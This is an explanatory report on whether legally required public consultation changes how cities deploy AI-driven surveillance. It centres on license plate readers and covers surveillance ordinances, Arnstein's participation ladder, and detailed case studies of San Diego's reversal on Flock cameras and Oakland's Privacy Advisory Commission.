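# Does Mandated Public Consultation Change How Powerful AI Systems Are Deployed?

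## What a consultation duty requires and how to tell whether it mattered

A consultation duty is a legal requirement to hear the public, or a body representing it, before or during the use of a system. Such duties now cover some uses of artificial intelligence (AI), including police cameras, driverless taxis and software that screens welfare claims. They give people a chance to speak but not necessarily leverage, meaning the ability to get a deployment stopped, delayed or changed against the wishes of the agency or company running it.

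Fresno, California, held a hearing of this sort on December 3, 2026. The city council debated for two and a half hours whether to sign a contract of roughly $26.6 million with Axon, a police technology company. The deal included 88 automated license plate readers to replace those of a rival, Flock Safety. Residents had campaigned against the Flock cameras for almost a year and objected just as strongly to Axon's. The council approved the contract unanimously (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*). It required the cameras to stay off until an ordinance on their proper use comes back for a vote.

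Two councilmembers had held a town hall that same week, and dozens of residents came. The existing draft rules would limit data storage to 30 days and ban facial recognition on the footage, according to Morano (2026), in *As Fresno prepares to ditch Flock cameras, residents call for guardrails*. A working group of critics, supporters, police staff, city lawyers and a criminologist was revising them in private. So residents who wanted no plate readers at all helped write the rules for them. Whether that amounts to influence depends on what the council would have done without consulting them.

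### Which systems count as powerful

Here, a powerful AI system is one that can affect many people's liberty, income or safety. The largest general-purpose models, the kind behind the best-known chatbots, also count because so many people and businesses use them for so many things.

An automated license plate reader (ALPR) belongs on that list, though it may look like a simple camera on a pole. Its software reads plates, often identifies vehicles by other features, and builds a searchable record of their movements. Flock Safety tells customers that its cameras send images to the cloud, where machine learning reads the plate and analyzes attributes such as color and make. Police can then search the results across a whole city and well beyond it. In *National LPR Network*, the company claims coverage in 49 states.

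The cameras are in more than 6,000 communities, and their software keeps gaining functions. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, which drew on a *WIRED* investigation, reports that Flock is testing a tool that takes a place, a period and a pattern of behavior and finds matching vehicles or people, without starting from a plate or name. Flock did not dispute the features but said they may change before any wider release.

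Courts have so far set few limits on how police use plate readers. As of July 2025, no federal appeals court had decided whether a police query of a plate reader database is a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Automated License Plate Readers*. That leaves much of the decision about their use to city councils, state legislatures and the police.

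Facial recognition software, the other police technology that recurs in these disputes, compares a face in an image with those in a database to suggest who the person is. A wrong suggestion can lead police to arrest the wrong person.

### Being heard and having power

Consultation takes several forms, which run here from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the agency or company must do | Who outside it can say no |
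|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell people that a system exists or is coming | Nobody |
| Comment period | Accept written views for a set time | Nobody |
| Hearing | Let people speak at a public meeting | Nobody, unless the body that hears them also votes |
| Advisory board | Submit plans to an appointed citizen body, which reviews and recommends | Nobody |
| Approval requirement | Win a vote, usually of an elected council, before buying or using the system | The council |
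| Permit or veto | Get a regulator's permission, or survive another body's vote to overturn the decision | The regulator or the body with the veto |

Some places impose only some of the duties in the table. New York City requires police to take public comment on a proposed technology but does not require the city council to approve it, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. California Civil Code section 1798.90.55 requires a public agency to offer public comment at a regular meeting before it starts a plate reader program, but does not tie the comment to a vote. Even a right only to speak has some value. In September 2026, people in Springfield, Missouri, came to talk about a resolution that would order a review of police plate readers, but the council voted 5–3 to send it to a committee without hearing them, according to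 Wilkins (2026), *Crowd of Angry Citizens Loses It After City Council Fast-Tracks Resolution*.

Even under stronger forms of the duty, a council's vote against a system may not end its use. In October 2026 the Los Angeles City Council voted 9–6 to veto a police trial of Axon plate readers, but the trial went ahead because a veto needed ten votes (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*). Denver's council voted 12–0 in May 2025 against extending a plate reader contract, but the mayor's administration had already withdrawn its support for the proposal and planned to keep the existing pilot running (Axios, 2025, *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected*).

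*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) is the classic account of the gap between being heard and having power. It draws on American urban renewal and anti-poverty programs to describe eight rungs of participation. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or to "cure" them. Informing, consultation and placation come next. Arnstein called these tokenism because people can hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. On the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, residents bargain with officials, hold most of the seats, or run the program themselves.

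Public hearings belong to the consultation rung. Advisory boards usually belong one rung higher, to placation, but drop to the bottom if officials fill them with people who will endorse anything. Arnstein illustrated the difference with two cities. At a meeting in New Haven, an official told 300 residents that their presence was an example of participation in planning, then asked for a show of hands for and against a health clinic. In Philadelphia, officials asked community leaders at a hastily called meeting to endorse a finished grant application of more than 400 pages. A spokesman threatened a neighborhood protest, and the city gave way. Residents rewrote the section on their own role and won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, money for their own staff, and the right to hold plans back from the city council until both sides had settled their differences. The Philadelphia residents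 could endanger a federal grant that the city wanted, which the New Haven residents had not yet managed to do.

Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder is a simplification, since neither officials nor residents are a single bloc and real programs might have 150 rungs with blurred boundaries. The ladder also leaves out obstacles to greater participation, such as racism among officials or a lack of organization and technical knowledge among residents.

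Two more limits of Arnstein's ladder matter for AI. First, consultation on a low rung can still have a real effect. In Arnstein's own example, Denver planners wanted to give poor residents consumer education, learned from them that the overpriced local shops also gave credit and cashed checks, and agreed to set up credit institutions instead, although the residents had no veto. Second, it is unclear where an elected council belongs on the ladder. Arnstein counted councils among the powerholders. She cited Adam Walinsky, who answered the claim that councils represent their communities by noting that Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York neighborhood of 450,000 people, had received no urban renewal money in the program's first 15 years. On this view, requiring council approval moves the final decision from the police to politicians, and residents gain only to the extent that those politicians answer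 to them. That seems right, though an approval requirement still offers residents a good deal more than a police department's internal purchasing process usually does.

### How a surveillance ordinance works

Many of the American cases involve surveillance ordinances, which are city or county laws that require disclosure, public review and usually council approval of surveillance technology. The argument for these laws is that courts act too late. Fidler (2020) pointed out in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* that federal courts took more than ten years to rule consistently that police need a warrant to use Stingrays, devices that can monitor location and communications, and that the devices were widespread by then.

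Many of the ordinances follow Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), a model bill from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The current text, the ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), names both plate readers and facial recognition. The process runs roughly as follows.

1. The department goes to the council before it applies for a grant, asks for bids, buys or borrows a technology, or puts an approved one to a new use.
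2. It publishes an impact report, which describes the technology, its purpose, its cost, the risks to civil rights and the planned safeguards. With it comes a use policy, the written rules on who may use the technology, for what, and how the department keeps and shares the data.
3. Both documents must be online for at least 21 days before the council's hearing, where people can testify in person or in writing. A city can add neighborhood meetings at this stage, like Fresno's town hall.
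4. An advisory board gives its view. The model bill asks its committee only for general guidance once a year, but some cities have a board that reviews each proposal.
5. The council votes. It may approve only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the proposal safeguards civil liberties, and the technology will not fall harder on any one community. It can also send the documents back for revision.
6. Every year the department reports on use, data sharing, complaints, violations and cost, and holds a community meeting within 30 days. This is the annual review: if the technology no longer meets the standard for approval, the council must end its use or change the policy.

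Technology already in use goes through the same process, and the department must stop using it if the council has not approved it within 180 days of the submission. Any person can sue over a violation. The model bill relaxes the use rules only in a declared state of emergency. Some cities add a broader exigent-circumstances exception, which lets an agency use a technology without prior review when it judges that there is an emergency.

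Much depends on what reviewers get to see, and when. In March 2026 Berkeley's citizen Police Accountability Board reviewed plans to put the city's plate readers, fixed cameras, private video feeds and drones on Flock's platform. It received the contract covering all of them less than 27 hours before its meeting. Its *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) still listed terms that none of the police department's reports had disclosed. Flock could keep anonymized data forever and upgrade its platform without the city's consent, and the city could not leave early unless it proved a serious breach. The board asked for nine amendments and a delay. Most boards do not get to compare the summary with the contract, so they rarely see such plain evidence of information asymmetry, the gap between what an agency or vendor knows about a system and what reviewers and the public are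 told.

### How to test for influence

The same four questions apply to every case. What did the agency or company propose? What did the deciding body decide? Was the deployment stopped, delayed, altered, or carried out as planned? What would probably have happened without the consultation?

News reports usually answer the first three. All four outcomes occurred with plate readers in 2026:

- Mountain View, California, stopped. The council ended its Flock contract in February.
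- Richmond, California, delayed. In September its council put off approval until staff had compiled data on whether the cameras help solve crimes, as Umanzor (2026), in *City council wants proof that license-plate readers solve crimes*, reported.
- Cleveland altered its program. The council voted 9–6 in July to renew for only six months, with several added privacy protections, according to WYSU's *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails* (2026).
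- Sugar Hill, Georgia, changed nothing. It kept its two cameras in October on the mayor's tie-breaking vote, according to WSB-TV's *Flock surveillance camera battle comes down to tiebreaking vote from mayor* (2026).

The fourth question is harder. In the City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026), the mayor credited "significant feedback from residents" for the decision. But the police chief had switched off all 30 cameras three weeks earlier. According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board, police had discovered that more than 250 other California agencies had run some 600,000 unauthorized searches through a setting nobody had told police about. Because the chief had publicly lost confidence in the vendor, the contract would probably have ended regardless of who came to the meeting. Residents may have affected something narrower, such as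 whether the city looked for a replacement.

Berkeley is a better case for consultation, since the council postponed its vote after its board recommended doing so. But hundreds of residents also spoke against the plan, until past one in the morning (The Mercury News, 2026), so it is hard to tell how much the board's advice contributed to the delay.

Timing, the reasons officials give and the choices of similar cities with no duty to consult can help show whether consultation changed a decision. The usual rival explanations are scandals, lawsuits, budgets and elections. In Fresno, the purchase went ahead with a condition that altered it modestly. The draft rules existed before the town hall, so some rules were probably coming anyway. The long campaign may well have prompted the draft, but residents organized that campaign without any law requiring it.

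This test misses any influence the duty has before a request is made. A police chief who expects a hostile hearing may never ask for the technology. The model bill's yearly public tally covers requests that departments submitted and the council approved, rejected or sent back, so it leaves out ideas that were never submitted. In 2020, Fidler found no sign that four of the fourteen places with such laws had used them. All four were small, and perhaps their police had nothing to propose. But there would also be no sign of use if the law had deterred the police from asking, or if they were buying equipment without telling anyone.

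This makes approval rates a poor measure. A council that approves every request may not be scrutinizing them, or the police may have already trimmed their requests to win approval. Withdrawn budget lines, internal emails and comparisons with neighboring cities can sometimes show which, but researchers seldom have them. Systems can also grow without a proposal. The search setting in Mountain View was active on 29 of the 30 cameras from the day they were installed, but the city's police did not know about it, so the city had no occasion to hold a hearing.

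## San Diego's license plate readers and streetlight cameras, 2020 to 2026

San Diego requires almost every kind of consultation that a city can impose on its police. The department must hold meetings in each council district, go before an advisory board, win a council vote and return for an annual review. The council let police keep about 500 plate readers in December 2025 and took them away eleven months later, both times under the same law. This reversal is an unusually good chance to see how much the consultation contributed to the council's decisions.

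### The first cameras and the TRUST Ordinance

In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with built-in cameras and sensors. The Sustainability Department had pitched them as a source of data on traffic and parking. Police took well over a year to realize that about 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, according to a San Diego Union-Tribune article that appears in *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), by the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA). PANA works with immigrants and refugees and helped lead the fight against the cameras. In 2018 police began using the footage to solve crimes, including a deadly shooting at a fast-food restaurant. The footage also helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man.

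Police use of the cameras caused an outcry. Privacy and civil rights groups joined with technology experts to form the TRUST SD Coalition. By late summer 2020, protest alone had shut down the whole system, since San Diego had no surveillance ordinance then.

The ordinance grew out of that fight. In January 2020 the Sustainability Department brought a draft policy on streetlight data to a council committee. The committee unanimously rejected it and asked for broader surveillance rules, and in July the coalition presented its own draft, according to the recitals in a City of San Diego ordinance. The council passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance in August 2022.

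Much of the surveillance ordinance resembles the ACLU's model bill. The current text, the City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), requires a department to hold a public meeting in every council district where it will use a technology. The department then sends its impact report and use policy to the Privacy Advisory Board, which can support the proposal, ask for changes, object or take no position. If the board does not act within 90 days, staff may go to the council without its advice. The council must consider any advice the board gives but need not follow it. The council may approve a technology only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the proposal safeguards civil rights, and no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.

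Each year departments report on the technologies the council has approved, and the board advises whether their use should continue, change or stop. However, a use policy stays in force until the council changes it, so the cameras can stay on if the council does nothing. People can sue for at least $1,000 over material violations, but the city first gets 30 days to fix the problem.

### The 2023 proposal and the unnamed vendor

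The board's first members took their seats on March 15, 2023, and learned the same day that police wanted 500 streetlight cameras with built-in plate readers. The impact reports and use policies arrived on April 11 and named no vendor. Police presented the plan to the board on April 27, after holding all nine of their community meetings.

The board then sent 80 written questions. Police answered them in late May (May 25 according to police, May 30 according to the board). They named Ubicquia as the streetlight vendor and disclosed that it might hire another company, not yet named, to supply the plate readers. The board sent 28 more questions on June 13 and three more on June 16, including who would supply the plate readers and what the proposed contracts contained.

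Charles Lara, an acting police captain, replied that there was no contract to show. In *The San Diego Police Department's Response*, Lara (2023) argued that the ordinance required departments to come to the board before "soliciting proposals" from any company. Reviewers would therefore have to judge a new technology on its merits while other city departments handled the purchase, and Lara told the board to expect the same with future proposals. More specific safeguards could follow once a vendor was under contract.

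The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board thought a privacy review was impossible without the company's name. Its draft memo to the council, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, pointed out that the ordinance asked for product descriptions from manufacturers. The memo also said that some plate reader companies share data with immigration authorities or with police in other states, and that reviewers need the company's name to check for such arrangements, its security record, and its ability to delete data on time.

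The board also had questions about the AI. Police had told the board that Ubicquia would use data from the system to "train the computer vision model", and that machine learning in the plate readers would identify vehicles by more than their plates. The proposal did not explain how these features worked or whether police meant to use them.

Lara had a point about the order of events. Holding the review before the search for a supplier lets the public in before the city has committed itself, though reviewers will necessarily have less detail to work with. But the clause he quoted only restricts asking companies for proposals, so a department could still tell reviewers which company it has in mind. By June, police could describe Ubicquia's security certification and how its cameras encrypted video. On September 29 the city signed a sole-source contract (one without competing bids) with Ubicquia,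 with Flock Safety as the plate reader subcontractor, according to *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*, a later memo by two council leaders (LaCava and Lee, 2025). Since there was no competition to protect, the city had little reason to keep Ubicquia's name out of the original documents. The case for naming Flock is weaker, because police may not have settled on it by then.

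The lack of a vendor also created a deadlock over safeguards. Lara read the ordinance as making the board responsible for drafting any changes it wanted to the use policy. The board replied that it could not draft safeguards for a system it knew so little about. It also listed repeated invitations to meet that police had not accepted. Lara responded that police had attended two board meetings at which members asked them nothing, and that any discussions should mainly take place in public sessions. By the city's count, the board's 90-day review period ended on July 11, but the board maintained that the period had never started because the documents were incomplete.

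They also disagreed about whether the cameras worked. Lara cited places such as Cobb County, Georgia, where police credited plate readers with part of their success and said they had solved every homicide in two years. The board called such stories anecdotal and cited a randomized experiment in Arizona that found no statistically significant effect on auto theft. In San Diego, police had used the earlier streetlight cameras in 400 of more than 500,000 cases, and said that 100 of those crimes would otherwise have gone unsolved.

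Lara calculated that the system's $2 million annual cost would pay for 13 officers working a total of 22,100 hours a year, while 500 cameras would run for 4.38 million hours. That comparison treats an hour of recording as equal to an hour of police work. His better argument was that the department had not filled all its budgeted positions in any year he reviewed, going back to fiscal 2006, so more money for officers would probably not have added any.

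Lara also treated the constitutional question as settled, because a county grand jury had reported in 2022 that the old cameras raised no valid privacy issues. That report does not bind courts, and the board had better reason to assume that the Fourth Amendment might apply. Lara refused to answer the last three questions, about lawsuits and complaints against the police, saying they fell outside the board's remit.

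By June 15 the board, which counted comments rather than people, had received 294 against the proposal and 37 in favor. They came through an online form in English and Spanish, by email, and at two listening sessions, one over Zoom and one in a library in District 8, where police planned to put the most cameras. The city provided no translation at those sessions, the board's regular meetings or the police meetings, so some of the people most worried about immigration enforcement may have struggled to take part. The comments can't be taken as the view of the whole city, because people with strong views are the most likely to comment.

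The board advised the council to reject both proposals as written. A split council agreed to install the 500 cameras anyway, according to Figueroa (2025), in *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?*

In January 2024, police found and fixed a fault that had left the new system's database open to searches by other police agencies in California. Outside agencies had by then run thousands of searches, according to OB Rag's *Mayor Gloria Hypes License Plate Readers, But Fails to Mention Abuses* (2025), an opinion piece on a local news blog that opposes the cameras. According to the same piece, police told the board only in June 2025, after a public records request. In a statement to KPBS (2025), the local public broadcaster, Mayor Todd Gloria blamed a "configuration error" that had lasted for "a brief amount of time". The city had started weekly audits by then.

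In November 2025 Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the board that Flock's system shares data by default and that customers have to restrict sharing themselves. The board did not know in 2023 that the vendor was Flock, so it had no chance to ask about that default. Even if it had known, it might have missed the problem, as police in Mountain View did with a similar setting.

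### How the city loosened the law

The council had meanwhile begun to relax the ordinance. The original law gave departments one year to take the technologies they already used through the new process, and they identified about 300. At a council meeting in July 2023, a city official estimated that this would require about 2,700 community meetings, one for each technology in each of the nine districts, according to StateScoop, a news site on government technology. The estimate may be too high, since the current text does not appear to stop a department from covering several technologies at one meeting. Still, the board's chair, Ike Anyanetu, said the city had not fully reviewed any of the technologies.

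Mayor Gloria first asked the council to abolish the deadline for approving the city's surveillance technology. KPBS (2023) reported that his administration reversed course after its own inquiries and a critical letter from the TRUST SD Coalition, which proposed a three-year extension instead. The council adopted the extension unanimously (KPBS, *San Diego City Council extends deadline for approval of city's surveillance technology*, 2023). The grace period grew from one year to four with the agreement of the coalition, which had pushed for the law. The coalition probably preferred a late deadline to none, and it stopped the mayor from abolishing the deadline.

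In early 2024 the council made further changes that campaigners did not support. Gloria's argument, according to KPBS (2024), was that the ordinance was too broad and got in the way of city operations. That was fair for some of the items that the amended law exempts, such as payroll software and medical equipment. Other exemptions matter more:

- Staff on federal task forces do not have to follow the ordinance in their task force work. Many people who commented in 2023 had feared exactly this kind of link with federal agencies.
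- The city does not need approval for technology that it uses to investigate its own employees.
- Police do not need approval for software that analyzes data from technology the council has already approved.

The law now also requires manufacturers' product descriptions only "if available", which supports the police side of the 2023 dispute. Once the council has approved a use policy, the city can sign new contracts without public review unless the contracts expand what the technology can do. EFF called the changes "a stunning reversal".

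The 90-day limit creates another weakness. The board can make a recommendation only by a majority vote at a meeting with a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present. If too many seats are empty, the board cannot act, and after 90 days staff may take a proposal to the council without a recommendation. The council still has to vote, but without the only review that comes from outside the department.

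Under the amended ordinance, the extended deadline of September 9, 2026 marked the start of the reviews rather than the end. By that date, staff had to give the board a list of the existing technologies that still needed approval. The board then ranks them by potential impact on civil rights, and within 60 days staff must begin submitting at least one a month. At that minimum pace, submitting 60 technologies would take five years.

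In July 2026, as the date approached, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026) received a list of technologies it had yet to review. The review was expected to start by September. City departments, including the library, the transportation department and the city attorney's office, were still preparing the documents. The city must stop using one of these technologies if the council has not authorized it within four council meetings of first considering it. That count starts only when the council takes up a technology, so the city can apparently keep using one that is still waiting for review. The ACLU's model bill is stricter because its 180-day limit starts when the department makes its submission.

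### The first annual review

The plate readers came up for their first annual review in late 2025. The council had made their continued use depend on the outcome when it adopted that year's budget, according to Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader*, a city web page that strongly favors the cameras.

Seven members, enough for a quorum, took part in the board's November 5 meeting. The minutes record nine public comments, none in favor of the cameras. A professor at the University of California, San Diego, told the board that immigration raids had already made students and campus workers uneasy and that the plate readers made it worse. Another speaker said that police seemed to have ignored earlier recommendations, and others wanted the board to stop refining the rules and call for a shutdown.

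The board instead adopted two conditional memos, both unanimously. The first recommended that the council "cease the use of" the plate readers "until completion of the modifications" that the board set out. The second recommended that the council approve the revised use policy, "contingent on completion of the modifications detailed in the PAB report", according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026). Together, the memos recommended a pause until police fixed specific problems, followed by approval, rather than a permanent ban.

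The first memo, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), stated that police and Flock were not complying with the ordinance. It set four conditions for continued use:

1. Flock had to state in writing that it had followed the use policy, that nobody outside had received or accessed the data beyond the cases police had reported, and that there had been no breaches.
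2. Police had to start regular checks on Flock, including a review of its outside audits.
3. Police had to summarize the public's complaints and respond to them.
4. Police and the city's technology department had to write down which of them was responsible for what.

The first condition shows how much the city relied on Flock's word. The audit logs probably showed only who had used San Diego's own part of Flock's system, so the city had no practical way to check whether anyone had accessed the data through the wider platform. Nobody at the city appeared to be reading Flock's audits, and the one the board saw did not cover privacy.

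In its memo, the board thanked the police for working closely with it and for improving their annual report. It attributed some of the gaps to the city's lack of professional privacy staff, which left compliance to people without the right training. The board also found it hard to weigh the risks against the benefits. For example, the police report credited plate readers with helping in 11 homicide investigations but did not give the total number of homicides. Figueroa later said that the city had 36 homicides in 2024 and that the readers had helped in nearly a third of the cases.

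The full council took up the matter on December 9, along with the rest of the 54 surveillance technologies that police use. It heard more than 100 speakers, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025), then voted 5–3, with one member absent, to approve the policies that kept the plate readers running. *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network* (Figueroa, 2025) described the readers as the most polarizing item on the list. Every council member acknowledged that the readers helped police, KPBS reported. Sean Elo-Rivera, an opponent, said Flock could not or would not stop others from abusing its technology.

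The cameras stayed on, and the board's advice about the contract was still outstanding. The next day Council President Joe LaCava and his deputy, Kent Lee, asked police to invite information from other plate reader companies. They cited "a significant shift at the federal level" and public concern about Flock, and wanted to use the opportunity to address the recommendations of the board and the council. That same month, police signed another contract with Flock, for a platform called Nova, without taking it through the review process. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that police considered the platform exempt, possibly because of the 2024 exemption for software that analyzes data from approved technology. Critics objected when the deal came to light in April.

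The consultation had some effect in 2025. Police revised their annual report and use policy, and the program now had weekly audits. But the board did not get the pause it had requested.

### The council switches the cameras off

In June 2026 four councilmembers tried to use the city budget to cancel the contract, which cost about $2 million a year, but they fell one vote short, according to Voice of San Diego. On October 13 Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the readers in 2025, announced his support for ending the contract, which gave opponents a majority (McWhinney 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*).

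Eight days later, a council committee voted to end the contract. The full council still had to agree, and the mayor could veto the decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*). Police made a concession that day, saying officers would no longer be able to give "other" as their reason for searching the database (Hargrove and Balc, 2026, *San Diego police will no longer use "other" as reason for searching*).

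It then became public that the department had used the plate readers in an internal investigation to track one of its officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. Two more council members who had voted for the readers in 2025, Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, withdrew their support. According to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), that gave opponents enough votes to override a veto. LaCava moved the annual review up from December to November 16, and on the Friday before the meeting Gloria said he would not veto a decision to end the contract.

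Police told NBC 7 that they had used the readers in six investigations into specific allegations of employee misconduct, and that the use policy allowed this. But in June 2023 Lara had told the board that police would use the technology after a felony or to find missing people. The board's draft memo had objected that the proposed list of uses was open-ended and could lead to "scope creep", and had asked for a complete list. With a complete list, the council would at least have had to decide whether to include internal investigations.

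On November 16, after several hours of comments, nearly all against Flock, the council voted 7–0 to withdraw permission for the plate readers, with Von Wilpert and Jen Campbell absent. It then voted 5–2 to withdraw permission for the streetlight cameras, with Campillo and Vivian Moreno against. The two systems came in a single contract worth nearly $12 million and the city could not separate them, according to Balc (2026), in *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*. A year earlier, the board had criticized the Flock arrangement for being only an addendum to the Ubicquia contract and asked for a separate one. If the city had followed that advice, the council could have judged the streetlight cameras separately.

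The council ended the authorization that let police use the technology, which opened the way to ending the contract. Some news reports described the decision as terminating the contract itself. The council also renewed permission for dozens of other police technologies. The cameras stayed on their poles at first, KPBS reported in *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026).

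By noon the next day, every officer had lost access to the system except two administrators who were shutting it down. On November 20, Flock confirmed that it had disconnected its services. Police can keep data they had already saved as evidence, and the city is working with Flock to delete the rest. Ubicquia is to remove the cameras at no cost to the city. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off a network of fixed plate readers.

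### What changed the council's mind

The consultation process alone cannot explain the reversal, because the council went through the same process in 2025 and still renewed the program. The chamber was packed then too, and the council had the board's advice and knew that outside agencies had searched the data.

The national backlash against Flock better explains the first part of the shift. LaCava and Lee were already citing federal policy and Flock's reputation in December 2025. In July 2026 the Los Angeles police announced that they would stop working with Flock over its use of data. By the fall the issue was influencing the midterm elections, according to *After Flock Safety backlash, San Diego could become largest city to shut* (Balc, 2026). Whitburn switched sides three weeks before election day. Both the backlash and the election could explain that timing, and the evidence does not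 separate them. Cities with no surveillance ordinance were also leaving Flock, so San Diego might well have done the same without one.

The local scandal explains the last two switches more directly. Campillo said the department's conduct "calls the entire program into question" and demanded an audit. But opponents already had five votes by then, enough to win unless the mayor vetoed. The scandal made a veto pointless and probably brought the vote forward by a few weeks.

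The annual review gave the council a convenient way to act, because the item was already due and LaCava only had to move it. The council could also withdraw permission directly instead of fighting over the budget or the contract. The review does not seem to have been essential, since the committee had voted to end the contract in October. It is uncertain whether the full council would have followed without the review, but it had enough votes to do so.

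The ordinance probably mattered more in two other ways. First, it gave campaigners regular occasions to make their case. Members of the TRUST SD Coalition spoke to the board in November 2025 and to the council a year later, and opponents could cite the specific faults recorded in the board's memos. Second, it gave the council clear authority over police technology. A simple majority could withdraw permission, subject to the mayor's veto, whereas in Los Angeles that fall a council majority had been unable to stop a police trial of plate readers.

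That authority helped residents only once the council agreed with them. Most people who commented in 2023 opposed the cameras, and the board advised against them, but the contract ran for more than three years before the council switched the cameras off.

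## Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission first met in 2016, nearly seven years before San Diego's board, and it drafted the city's surveillance ordinance. In October 2025 it advised the council to reject a contract with Flock Safety. The council approved the contract 7–1 two months later, but by late August 2026 the city had not signed it.

### Where the commission came from

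In 2013 Oakland was building the Domain Awareness Center, a control room meant to combine feeds from cameras, license plate readers and gunshot detectors across the city and its port. Federal port security grants were paying for it. Residents protested for months, and in March 2014 the council confined the project to the port. A temporary citizens' committee then wrote a privacy policy for the reduced project and proposed a permanent body.

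Oakland's city council created the Privacy Advisory Commission in December 2015 and asked it to draft a surveillance law. Members worked on the text with city staff, discussed it at six monthly meetings and a public hearing, and approved it unanimously, according to a City of Oakland report (2017). The council passed the law in May 2018, also unanimously, according to CAIR California (2018), a Muslim civil rights group.

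Public participation in writing the law came close to partnership on Arnstein's ladder, but the law left the commission in an advisory role. Only the council's approval of new technology is binding, although the ACLU of Northern California's *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies* describes the technology as subject to "review and approval by the Privacy Advisory Commission and City Council".

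### What the ordinance requires

Oakland's process is much like San Diego's, whose later law has many of the same clauses, including the 90-day limit on the board's review. The impact report must include the manufacturer's product descriptions and manuals, any algorithm the system uses, and other governments' experience with it. The commission recommends that the council adopt, modify or reject the use policy.

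After considering the commission's advice, Oakland's council applies the same test as San Diego's. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) requires the council to find that the technology's "benefits to the community" outweigh its costs and that the proposal "will safeguard civil liberties and civil rights". The ordinance does not require the council to explain in writing why it disagrees with the commission.

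That leaves the weighing to the council's judgment, so a resident who thinks the council weighed badly probably has little basis for a lawsuit. Residents have much stronger grounds if they can show that police broke the procedure or a use policy. The ordinance treats any violation as an injury, and anyone can ask a judge to order the city to comply. People whose data the city collected or shared in violation of the rules can also claim damages of at least $1,000 or $100 per day of the violation, whichever is greater. The city pays the legal fees of residents who win. Oakland's ordinance has no equivalent of San Diego's 30-day waiting period.

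The law also bars the city from signing surveillance contracts whose secrecy clauses conflict with it. In 2018 Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, told Gizmodo that residents would now have a chance to speak up about any proposal for "predictive policing or other AI-powered surveillance". The council had already banned facial recognition when, in 2021, it extended the ban to software that identifies people from a distance by other physical traits, such as gait or voice. It also banned software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. Police cannot get approval for these tools through the review process unless the council first changes the law.

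The rules make exceptions for exigent circumstances that threaten death or serious injury and for events that draw 10,000 people or more. Police must stop using the technology when the emergency or event ends and report the use to the commission at its next meeting.

### The routine work

Most of the commission's work draws no crowds. On June 4, 2026, five members, the minimum for a quorum on the nine-seat commission, reviewed annual reports on six technologies: plate readers, the crime lab's DNA equipment, drones, infrared cameras on police helicopters, livestream transmitters and a data system at the Department of Violence Prevention. They voted 5–0 on each to recommend that the city keep it, according to minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026).

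The minutes record no discussion of four of the six. Police helicopters had carried the infrared cameras for about a decade, so commissioners may have had nothing new to ask. However, each vote also endorsed a finding that the technology's benefits outweigh its costs and that civil rights are safe, and the minutes give no reasoning for those four.

Some of this routine work shows how data moves between departments. The Public Works Department has cameras to catch people dumping trash illegally, and when police ask for the footage, the commission gets a report. The June agenda included one such request. At the same meeting, police asked to share plate reader records with Public Works and the city attorney in dumping cases. The commission supported the change but asked police to report the following year on whether it had worked. Without an ordinance, two departments could probably have arranged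 this without telling anyone.

Departments' annual reports are supposed to identify the race of each person a technology was used on, but the law lets the commission waive this if collecting the information would be too burdensome or would itself invade privacy. In June the commission recommended continuing the waiver for the crime lab. A waiver also makes sense for plate readers, since recording each driver's race would mean more surveillance. But waivers make it harder to see whether a technology affects one group more than others.

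The larger decisions since 2018 went as follows.

| Date | Matter | Commission | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Surveillance ordinance | Drafted it and approved it unanimously | Passed it unanimously |
| 2021 | Ban on predictive policing and remote biometric software | Worked with staff on the amendments | Passed it |
| 2022 | Rules for plate reader data | Chair endorsed a compromise | Passed it |
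| 2025 | Flock contract and camera policy | Voted 4–2 against | Approved 7–1, with conditions |

The council agreed with the commission in three of these four cases. Four prominent cases do not give a reliable approval rate, and the three agreements were partly settled before the vote because the commission had already negotiated with city staff or police. The Flock contract was the only case in which the commission and the police still disagreed when the council voted, and the council sided with the police.

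### The 2022 compromise

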